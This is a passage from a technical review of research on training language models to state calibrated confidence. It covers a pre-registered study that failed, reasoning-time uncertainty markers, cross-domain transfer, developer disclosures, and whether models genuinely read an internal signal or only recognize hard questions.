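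### A pre-registered failure and a post hoc rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* pre-registered its hypotheses and analysis plan, publishing them before data collection so that neither could be adjusted to fit the results. The study tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one response the confidence implied by agreement among ten sampled answers. The main hypothesis was that training would raise the AUROC of stated confidence on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. Another was that the improvement would also appear among questions of similar difficulty.

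The model answered 2,000 training questions ten times each. The number of right answers set the confidence target for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. A control model trained on the same answers with the targets randomly shuffled.

The experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, results that required stopping under the plan's decision rule. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model could minimize its loss by stating 95% every time.

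A post hoc version, outside the registered plan, used all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for the shuffled control and 0.701 for the entropy of the answer's first token. The best probe on the original model's hidden states still did better, at 0.837. The model had also learned only two levels of confidence. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. Its ECE was about 0.18. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. Training on wrong answers is probably not the cause, because the drop was almost the same when all the training questions had right majority answers.

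The hypothesis about questions of similar difficulty failed in this version too. Confidence did not vary among easy questions, the AUROC fell by 0.233 among medium ones, and its rise among hard ones could easily be due to chance.

The training targets are based on the number of right answers, so computing them requires an answer key. The paper describes the method as distilling the model's agreement with itself, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times agrees with itself perfectly and still gets a target of 5%. Using the answer key also explains why the ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999, and it means the training distilled a record of past errors more than agreement.

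On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. The accuracy gain probably has more to do with answer format than with knowledge, since the training set was 2,000 trivia questions. The shuffled control can't confirm this, because software could read only 66 of its 498 answers.

### Signals during reasoning and after it

A model that states its confidence only at the end cannot use it to change its earlier reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of report with a marker that the model writes during its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact.

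The reward for the final report was $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. This is Damani and colleagues' reward written in another form. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. A model that always stated its average accuracy of 35.8% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the training did more than lower every confidence.

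The marker had a simpler reward:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the marker does not change the answer, using it gives a higher expected reward when $3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p)$, that is, when the chance of being right is below 57%. The marker therefore shows whether the model's confidence is above or below one threshold, and where in the reasoning the doubt arose.

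Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably in large part because the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. In a comparison of error detectors, the trained marker method caught 88.3% of wrong answers, and 79.9% of the answers it flagged were wrong. A probe on the untrained model's hidden states did about as well. It caught 85.6% of wrong answers, and 88.9% of the answers it flagged were wrong, although the untrained model also made more errors to find.

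Either signal can determine when a model looks something up. Over five sets of factual questions, accuracy was 25.9% without retrieval and 28.4% when the untrained model always retrieved. It was 41.6% when the trained final confidence triggered retrieval for 48% of questions, and 40.9% when the trained marker triggered it for 61%. Using the untrained model's confidence and markers as triggers gave 21.8% and 20.5%. The comparison does not include the trained models with retrieval on every question, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better timing.

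Guo and colleagues also compared the hidden states before and after training, at the positions where the signals appear. Training on final confidence left the overall pattern of similarities between hidden states almost unchanged at every layer, but training on the marker changed it considerably in the late layers. They conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure the model already has. This is some of the best evidence for the reading account, though an overall similarity measure can miss a small change that matters for confidence.

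### Transfer to new subjects and other kinds of report

If training teaches a model to read one general confidence signal, the model should improve on any question about its confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with two tasks. In one, the model answers a question and rates its confidence. In the other, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

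Each question's training target began as the share of repeated samples that gave the most common answer. This share was then replaced with how often answers at that level of agreement were correct. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained to report raw agreement on GSM8K, its ECE was 0.37, compared with 0.04 for the corrected targets, while the AUROC was similar (0.79 and 0.76). Raw agreement was enough to teach the model to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but calibrating its confidence required an answer key.

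They trained on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, and tested confidence ratings on three new subjects. Each cell gives GPT-4.1-mini's ECE, then its AUROC:

| Test set | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.18, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.13, 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.18, 0.75 | 0.27, 0.69 | 0.15, 0.79 |
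| LegalBench (law) | 0.33, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.27, 0.58 | 0.15, 0.66 |

Training on ratings improved discrimination on all three subjects and calibration on two. It did not improve comparisons, and training on comparisons did not improve ratings overall. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines instead of drawing on a single uncertainty signal. Training on both gave the best discrimination in ratings, but Llama-3.1-70B's comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone.

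### What developers disclose

Nearly all of these experiments used small open models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that leading developers publish little about the calibration of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) has sections on factual hallucinations and on honesty under pressure, but no heading for the calibration of stated confidence.

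It does disclose how often the model abstains. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. This looks like a lower threshold for answering, with little change in the model's ability to tell which of its answers are right. An outside test of the earlier Claude Fable 5 points to the same distinction. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on that model's release, Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance.

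Figures like these reveal how a model trades errors against abstentions. They do not reveal whether a user should believe a stated "80%".

### Reading a signal or recognizing hard questions

Like a probe, a trained model can score well just by recognizing easy questions. Suppose half the questions in a test look easy and half look hard, and the model answers 90% of the easy-looking ones and 30% of the hard-looking ones correctly. If it learns to state those percentages as its confidence, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.81. These scores match those of many of the trained models above, even though the stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either half.

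Several results fit this explanation. The entropy targets of Jenane and colleagues depend only on the question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same target. In the pre-registered study, the gain disappeared among questions of similar difficulty. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a separate classifier that read the question and the written solution, but not the answering model's hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, close to the trained model's 0.69.

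Other results suggest that the models learned more than that. Zhang and colleagues compared GrACE with Apricot, a separate model that predicts confidence from the text alone. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, Apricot's AUROC fell by 16 points on average and GrACE's by 3.9. Chuang and colleagues tested Self-REF by removing the right option from half of the multiple-choice questions, which leaves the subject unchanged but makes every answer wrong. Self-REF's scores detected these cases better than the other confidence measures did, although its training had included no such questions.

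A more direct test would compare a model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the result. Researchers could also adapt Ashuach and colleagues' comparison between models by training a second model to predict the first model's errors and checking whether the first model still predicts them better.
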